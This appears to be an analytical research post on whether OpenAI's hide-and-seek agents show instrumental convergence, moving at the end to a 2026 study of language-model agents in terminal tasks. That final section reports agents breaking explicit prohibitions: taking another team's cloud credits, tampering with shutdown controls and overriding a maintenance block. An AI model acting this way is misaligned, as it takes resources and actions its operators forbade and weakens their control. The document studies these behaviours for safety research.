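Trapping seekers denies them more than locking a ramp does, because a trapped seeker can't reach any of the food, while a seeker without a ramp can still search the arena. The hiders could also have trapped immobile seekers in the main game, but Baker and colleagues do not report that they did. If they didn't, one possible reason is that a fort around the hiders blocks the seekers' view just as well as a trap around the seekers. In the food-protection game, such a fort would protect only the food inside it.

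However, the trap is weaker evidence for convergence than it looks, because OpenAI rewarded the hiders for denying food to the seekers. The hiders have no use for the food, and apart from the boundary penalty, their reward depends entirely on how little of it the seekers collect. Only the pushing and trapping are instrumental, and agents with a goal of their own might not do either.

### Settings in which hiders left the ramps alone

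Baker and colleagues also compared seven hide-and-seek settings that differed in how much the starting conditions varied, using the same batch size for all of them. Hiders learned ramp defence in four of the settings. In the other three, which had one agent on each side and no walls, training stopped after two stages.

In the two variants with random starting positions, the hiders used boxes as moving shields. A ramp helps a seeker get over a fixed barrier but is much less useful against a hider that keeps moving. The seekers never learned to use ramps, so the hiders had nothing to gain by locking them.

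The third setting had fixed starting positions and seven boxes of fixed shapes. Baker and colleagues do not mention moving shields here, so the hiders probably built ordinary forts. The seekers still did not discover ramps, perhaps because they seldom came across a useful one by chance when every game started the same way.

In the main game too, hiders began defending ramps only after seekers had begun climbing them. This suggests that hiders learned to deny resources in response to a particular threat, although the time needed to lock a ramp would also discourage them from locking harmless ones.

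### Rewards for novelty

OpenAI's novelty experiments, in which agents moved boxes without evident purpose, removed the opposition altogether. In the simplest version, an agent's reward for reaching a situation S is

0.1/√N(S),

where N(S) is the number of times that S has occurred so far. The first visit earns 0.1 and the hundredth earns 0.01. The researchers also tried random network distillation, which trains one network to predict the output of another, fixed network and rewards the agent when the prediction is poor. Predictions tend to be poor in unfamiliar situations.

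A single agent moved boxes most when the definition of a situation included only the boxes' positions, and much less when it also included their rotation and speed.

The lack of purpose fits the view that denial needs an opponent, but these experiments are a poor test of it. The researchers measured how far agents and boxes moved, not how often agents locked anything. The novelty reward also discourages locking, because a box that stays in one place soon stops producing new situations. OpenAI changed the reward and removed the opposition at the same time, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. An agent with some other goal and no opponent might still lock a box to keep it in a useful place.

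### A pretrained agent in October 2026

The *AgentGarten* variant of hide-and-seek still sets a hider against a seeker, but it uses pretrained agents instead of agents that learn the game from scratch. The hider prepares the scene before the seeker takes over. Both agents run on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and start with no lessons from earlier games. A physics simulator keeps track of where everything is, and a video model turns its output into the first-person images that the agents see. The agents never receive object coordinates or each other's observations.

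Between rounds, the model's weights stay the same and only its written instructions change. The hider and seeker each have a "playbook" made up of short files that each hold one lesson and may include code. Each player reviews its own programs and the images it was allowed to see, identifies what went wrong, and adds new lessons to its playbook. In the next round, it decides which lessons apply to the new layout.

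Two strategies from 2019 recurred. A hider moved a panel to block an entrance, and a seeker carried a ramp to an inner wall and climbed over. In one game the seeker's jump fell short, so it moved the ramp closer to the wall and tried again. The web text used to train a model probably includes accounts of OpenAI's widely reported experiment, so the model may not have invented these strategies independently.

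The study reports no ramp or box denial and no surfing. The absence of denial is somewhat surprising, because a hider could deny the ramp without a lock by dragging it into its shelter, as in the one-room game. A model that can identify a ramp's purpose should be able to work this out. But the hiders may have had little time to respond, since the seekers' first reported ramp crossings came as late as round 10. A hider's playbook may also have had no record of how the seeker got in, because a hider learns only from its own images, and these may not have shown the seeker's turn.

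The absence of surfing is easier to understand. The agents' general knowledge would lead them to try climbing a ramp, but also to assume that nobody can move a box by standing on it and pushing themselves. OpenAI's seekers started without such expectations and had hundreds of millions of games to find the trick by chance. It is also unclear whether movement in the new version would allow surfing.

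### Few reports of the later stages

The other re-implementations also stop at ramp defence. Mei and colleagues measured their system's speed by how long it took to reach that stage. In OpenAI's training, surfing took almost three times as many episodes to appear as ramp defence did in the default run, so a replication that ended at ramp defence would have been too short to show surfing.

In the one-room game, surfing is hardly possible once the hiders have learned ramp defence. The ramp is in the closed room and both boxes are in the room or its doorways, so a seeker outside has no ramp to climb or box to ride.

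These studies therefore give no reason to think that surfing was a fluke of OpenAI's runs. But they don't independently check surf defence, in which hiders lock boxes they have no use for, and the only evidence for it comes from OpenAI's own experiments.

Even the replications of ramp defence aren't fully independent. Yi Wu co-wrote OpenAI's paper and the one by Mei and colleagues, and also worked on the study by Chen and colleagues. Ingmar Kanitscheider, another author of OpenAI's paper, co-wrote the study that enlarged the one-room game. *AgentGarten* is the only re-implementation discussed here that shares no author with OpenAI's paper, and it reports no denial.

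### Opposition in every game with denial

The table compares how the agents' rewards were related in each game with the denial that the researchers reported.

| Game | Relation between the agents' rewards | Reported denial |
|---|---|---|
| Main game | Opposed | Locking ramps and spare boxes |
| One room, no ramp locks | Opposed | Pulling the ramp into the closed room |
| Food for hiders | Opposed over visibility, while only hiders gain from food | Locking the ramps at the boundary |
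| Food protection | Opposed | Trapping the seekers |
| One against one, no walls | Opposed | None |
| Novelty rewards | No opposition | None, but locking was not measured |
| Pretrained agents, hide-and-seek | Opposed roles | None |
| Pretrained agents, one-lane bridge | Shared success | None |

The last row comes from another world that the MirroS researchers built. Two cars, driven by separate agents, have to swap ends of a bridge that is wide enough for only one. A car on the bridge denies it to the other until it leaves. Both cars reached their destinations in all four rounds, and the time they needed fell from 71 to 41 seconds. Cooperation is as predictable here as denial is in hide-and-seek, because full success requires both cars to arrive, and an agent that held on to the bridge would have hurt its own result.

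The variants give fairly good evidence that denial is flexible. When hiders could not lock a ramp, they learned to pull it into their room, and when seekers needed no tools, hiders learned to confine the seekers themselves. A fixed routine of dragging ramps to the edge and locking them would not explain this. But OpenAI trained agents separately for these games, so the results show that training produces new methods of denial, not that one trained agent can switch between them.

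The evidence that denial is convergent is much weaker. Depending on the game, hiders were rewarded for visibility alone, for visibility and food, or for protecting food, but in every game with denial they lost reward when the seekers succeeded. No game gave two teams unrelated goals and tools that both could use.

It would not be hard to design a game that distinguishes securing a resource from denying it to others. Each team could collect its own food from behind its own wall, with three ramps in the arena and each team needing only one. A team that locked the ramp it was using would be securing a resource. If it also made the effort to lock the spare ramp, it would be denying a tool to agents whose success did it no harm.

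## Whether the agents learned a habit or a goal

The variants show what training can produce, but not what any one set of hiders learned. A hider may lock a ramp out of habit. In that case, training made locking more likely because it came before high rewards in past games, and now the sight of a loose ramp during preparation triggers it. Or the hider may be pursuing a goal. In that case, it locks the ramp because it expects to stay hidden longer if seekers can't use it, and it would stop if locking no longer helped.

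If a rat that has learned to press a lever for food keeps pressing after the food starts to make it ill, it has a habit, but if it stops, it was pressing to get the food. Similarly, an agent with a habit of locking ramps would probably lock only ramps, whereas one that sought control over tools as a means to an end might also try to control tools it had never seen.

A hider with a habit locks a ramp directly in response to what it observes, while a hider with a goal uses its observations to estimate the benefit of locking under the current rules, and locks if the estimate is high enough. Once seekers had learned to climb ramps, locking was usually beneficial, so both explanations fit what hiders did in the ordinary game. A test has to change the benefit of locking while leaving the hider's observations mostly the same, but it also has to give the hider some way of noticing the change.

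### What training strengthens

OpenAI's training method adjusts the policy to raise the average of

min( ℓA, clip(ℓ, 0.8, 1.2) × A ).

Here A is an action's score, meaning how much better the result was than expected, and ℓ is the action's new probability divided by its old one. The clip function keeps ℓ between 0.8 and 1.2. If a hider locks a ramp with probability 10% and the lock scores well, raising the probability to 12% improves the average, but raising it further in the same round adds nothing. Ten rounds of 20% increases would bring the probability to about 62%.

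This formula makes the hider more likely to repeat whatever it did before things went well, and the hider doesn't have to predict anything. The value function does predict future reward, but Baker and colleagues use it only in training, so a hider can't use it to choose actions.

A habit is the simpler explanation, though training doesn't rule out a goal. Predicting where seekers would take a loose ramp might earn the policy network more reward, and training would then strengthen those predictions too. Baker and colleagues did not look for such predictions inside the network.

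In all the reported experiments, one network played both sides, with an input indicating its team. It locked ramps away as a hider and dragged them to forts as a seeker, so any goal of keeping ramps from seekers would have to switch on and off with that input.

### Claims that hide-and-seek shows power-seeking

Accounts of AI alignment sometimes cite hide-and-seek as a case of learning systems gaining options by acquiring and protecting resources. This claim is based on Quanta Magazine's article and OpenAI's announcement, which report what the agents did but don't test why they did it. Baker and colleagues make no claim about power-seeking in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*. They write that hiders "intentionally modify their environment", but offer no evidence that would distinguish intention from reinforcement.

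"Protecting resources" is a fair description of locking a ramp. Whether the hide-and-seek agents also showed instrumental convergence came up in *instrumental convergence bounty*, a LessWrong discussion in which the original poster offered $100 for a surprising, natural and reproducible example. One commenter suggested hide-and-seek because the agents had used a physics glitch to win. The poster replied that unexpected behaviour wasn't enough, and asked for AI trained on unrelated tasks that had converged on particular goals, such as self-preservation or resource acquisition. That was a reasonable answer about the glitch, but the commenter had not mentioned the locks, which are much closer to the goals the poster listed.

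The locks might not have qualified for the prize either, because the poster also wanted cases with "a correct non-power-maximizing solution", such as duplicating a strawberry without taking over the world. Once seekers can climb ramps, locking the ramps is just good play. Another commenter thought the poster's requirements were too narrow, arguing that acquiring resources in a game is a central example of instrumental convergence and that a theory should pass ordinary tests first.

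Ramp locking would meet this broader standard even if it were a habit, because the standard concerns what agents end up doing. Knowing what agents end up doing is enough to predict what training will produce in a similar game, but predicting what a trained agent will do in an unfamiliar situation requires knowing how it chooses its actions.

### Extra hiders and ramps

The best evidence that the agents learned a general response comes from games with more objects or players than they had met in training. The hiders' reward fell only gradually when one or two ramps were added. It also fell only gradually with four to six hiders, compared with at most three in training, even though seekers had more hiders to spot.

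These results are evidence against a memorised routine of locking two ramps and then building. A seeker needs only one loose ramp, so hiders that always stopped after two would presumably have lost much more. But the hiders could still have learned a general habit of locking any loose ramp. The network processes every ramp with the same weights before combining the results, so it handles a third ramp in the same way as the first two. The habit would therefore carry over even if the hiders didn't understand what ramps are for.

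If hiders with such a habit secured each ramp 95% of the time, independently of the others, they would secure all of them in 90% of games with two ramps, 86% with three and 81% with four. This decline is also gradual, so the result can't distinguish a reliable habit from a goal. The evidence is even less direct because the published measure is the hiders' reward, not the number of ramps they locked.

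### Five new tasks

Baker and colleagues also trained the hide-and-seek agents further on five new tasks. They compared them with agents that started from random networks and agents that had first trained on rewards for novelty.

| Task | What the agent has to do | Result of training first in hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
| Object Counting | Watch six boxes disappear behind walls and report how many went each way | Slightly worse than training first on novelty |
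| Lock and Return | Find a box among six rooms, lock it and return to the start | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Sequential Lock | Discover the right order in which to lock four boxes, using ramps to cross between rooms | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Construction From Blueprint | Place a box on each of one to four marked sites | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Shelter Construction | Enclose a cylinder with boxes | Same final reward as a random start, but slightly slower learning |

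Shelter Construction is the task closest to fort building. The program traces 100 lines from the edges of the room towards a cylinder and subtracts 0.001 points at each step for every line that reaches it, so the agent has to block the lines with boxes. Hiders had practised this over hundreds of millions of games. If this had given them a general technique, they should have learned the task faster than agents that had never seen a box, but they learned it slightly more slowly.

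On both construction tasks, agents from the chasing stage, before any tool use, did about as well as agents from later stages. Baker and colleagues believe that the agents' skills are "entangled and difficult to fine-tune", meaning that further training can't easily separate the ability to build from everything else the network does in hide-and-seek. They suspect that the three gains came from reusing the network's representations of objects and rooms rather than its skills.

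Performance on Lock and Return improved with every stage, and agents from the last stage did 20% better than those from the first. Baker and colleagues attribute this to better memory. More practice at locking may also have helped, but that would be weak evidence of instrumental goals, because this task gives five points for the lock itself.

The poor transfer to construction suggests habits tied to one game more than a general aim of controlling tools, but the evidence is weak. Before each task, the researchers replaced the last layers of the network with random values. Those layers help turn the network's internal state into actions, so replacing them would have damaged either a habit or a goal. An agent may also have a goal but lack the skill to pursue it in a new setting. Most importantly, each task has only one agent, so there is no opponent to deny tools to.

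### Tests that would separate a habit from a goal

Baker and colleagues report none of the tests that would bear most directly on the question. One would be to make ramps useless to seekers and see whether trained hiders still lock them. However, the agents do not observe a ramp's size, so even a hider with a goal would keep locking ramps that had been made too low to climb from.

The hiders would have to be able to see the change. In an arena without boxes or interior walls, for example, they could see that seekers had nothing to climb over, and they would do better to spend the preparation phase getting away from the seekers. Hiders that stopped to lock the ramps anyway would be showing something like the rat's habit. But they might just be confused, because the arena would be unlike any they had trained in.

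Replacing the seekers with a neutral agent that ignores hiders would test whether locking depends on an opponent. But seekers can't move during preparation, so a harmless agent and a dangerous one look the same while the hiders are deciding what to lock. The neutral agent would have to move around near the ramps during that phase, while ignoring them, for long enough that hiders could tell the difference.

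OpenAI's agents have no way to receive an instruction, so their obedience can't be tested by forbidding locking and seeing whether hiders comply. Disabling the lock would leave them no choice. A penalty for locking would work only through further training, and the result would depend on the size of the penalty. If locking prevented a 208-point loss in half of all games, it would be worth 104 points per game on average, so a ten-point penalty per game would hardly discourage it. Hiders that kept locking despite that penalty would be playing well, so their behavior wouldn't be evidence of disobedience.

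Changing the hiders' goal is an equally awkward test, because trained agents don't observe their rewards. If the researchers changed the reward but stopped training, the hiders would behave exactly as before, whether they had learned a habit or a goal. If training resumed, the hiders could lose one habit and form another. A better experiment would train agents on many goals, with the current goal as an input, and then give them a goal they hadn't been trained on. If the agents then locked ramps only when doing so served the new goal, their behavior would be hard to explain as a habit.

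Chess programs make this kind of test easier because they choose moves by searching through possible continuations. The bounty went to a commenter called Hastings, who had changed the chess engine Stockfish so that it valued moving its king up the board. With a shallow search, it advanced the king at once, but with a deep search it mostly attacked the other player first, which made the king's journey safer. The goal was the same in both cases, so the attack came from the deeper search.

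Hastings had left the program's infinite value for checkmate in place, which gave it a second reason to attack, and another commenter suggested removing that value. Stockfish also assumes that its opponent's goal is the opposite of its own, so the example is no more informative than hide-and-seek about agents with unrelated goals. But it does offer a way to change an agent's goal or foresight without retraining it, which OpenAI's experiment lacks.

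### Forbidden shortcuts for language models

Language models can receive a new goal or a prohibition as text, without further training. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, as agents working at a computer terminal. Each of its seven tasks has an official procedure and a shortcut.

In one task, a team is about to run out of cloud-computing credits. The agent is allowed to scale down the team's services or request an extension, but it can also take credits from another team. This is both resource acquisition and denial, since the other team loses what the agent takes. In another task, the agent has to finish an analysis on a virtual machine that is due for shutdown, and it can tamper with the shutdown controls. This resembles self-preservation, although the agent is preserving the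 machine it works on rather than itself. For comparison, the researchers also included tasks with ordinary shortcuts, such as overriding a maintenance block.

In the baseline version of each task, the rules forbid the shortcut and the official procedure works. Seven other versions change the monitoring, the clarity of the rule, the stakes, the permission, the usefulness of the shortcut or the availability of the official procedure. With three runs of each combination, the study has 7 × 8 × 10 × 3 = 1,680 samples. Afterwards, a program checked the files and services to see whether the agent had taken the shortcut, so the scores don't rely on the agent's account.

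The agents took the shortcut in 86 samples, or 5.1%. Each version has 210 samples, so the published differences can be converted into rough counts. Compared with the baseline, the agents took the shortcut in 10 more samples when the rule was vague, 13 more when the shortcut was permitted, 33 more when the official procedure was blocked, and 3 fewer when the shortcut was permitted but useless. If the baseline had *a* cases, these five versions total 5*a* + 53. That total can't exceed 86, and *a* − 3 can't be negative, so the baseline had between 3 and 6 cases.

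| Version | Published difference in percentage points | Implied cases out of 210 |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure open | Baseline | 3 to 6 |
| Rule about the shortcut vague | 4.8 above baseline | 13 to 16 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 6.2 above baseline | 16 to 19 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 7.6 below permitted and useful | 0 to 3 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure blocked | 15.7 above baseline | 36 to 39 |

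Making the shortcut useless corresponds to making ramps useless to seekers in hide-and-seek. With permission held constant, the agents took a useful shortcut at least 16 times and a useless one at most three times, so they were not just using every tool they found. Blocking the official procedure had a much larger effect than raising the stakes, which suggests that the agents took shortcuts mainly when they had no other way to finish.

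Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues do not give separate overall rates for resource acquisition and self-preservation. Three tasks, involving cloud credits, a shutdown and a maintenance block, account for 73 of the 86 cases. Their combined rate was about 10%, compared with 1.4% for the other four. The two Gemini models account for 57 of the cases. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took a shortcut, though a model with a true rate of almost 2% could still produce no cases in 168 samples. The overall rate of 5.1% therefore describes this mix of models and tasks, not language models in general.

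### What a prohibition adds

The rules allowed the hiders to lock ramps and the reward favoured it, so a locked ramp can't show that an agent puts control over resources ahead of people's instructions. When a language model takes credits it was told not to take, it has put their usefulness ahead of the instruction, unless it misunderstood. Arguments about dangerous AI usually concern this kind of conflict, which more training in hide-and-seek would not produce.

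Only some of the 86 cases involve such a conflict, because in three of the eight versions the rule was vague or the shortcut was permitted. Without those, there are between 48 and 57 cases out of 1,050, or about 5%, in which an agent broke an explicit prohibition. Even when the official procedure was blocked, agents took the forbidden shortcut in fewer than a fifth of samples. In one run where it was blocked, GPT-5.5 reported that the team was still 500 credits short and left the task unfinished. Facing the same shortfall, GLM-5.1 took the credits from the other team and wrote that the finance department would reconcile the transfer later.

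A follow-up experiment makes misunderstanding a less likely explanation for some of the violations. With the official procedure blocked on the three tasks with the most shortcuts, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. A reminder to report obstacles instead of breaking the rules reduced this to 4 of 18, as did a more specific statement of the rule and an approved way to report that the task was blocked. In one of the remaining cases, Gemini 3 Flash acknowledged that transfers were outside the standard procedure and then made one. These samples are small. OpenAI's hiders differ from these models in that no comparable reminder could have changed what they did.

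Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues point out that their study records behaviour, not motives, and doesn't confirm the instrumental convergence thesis. The tasks are short and simplified, with no real users and no lasting consequences. Only 11 of the 1,680 samples contained clear signs that a model suspected a test, but a model might suspect one without writing so. The researchers found no evidence of coherent planning against users' intentions.

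The study also does not settle whether language models act from habit. A model that has learned to finish tasks may habitually use whatever tool removes an obstacle. It would then take shortcuts when the official procedure is blocked and take few when the shortcut is useless, which is roughly the pattern in the results.
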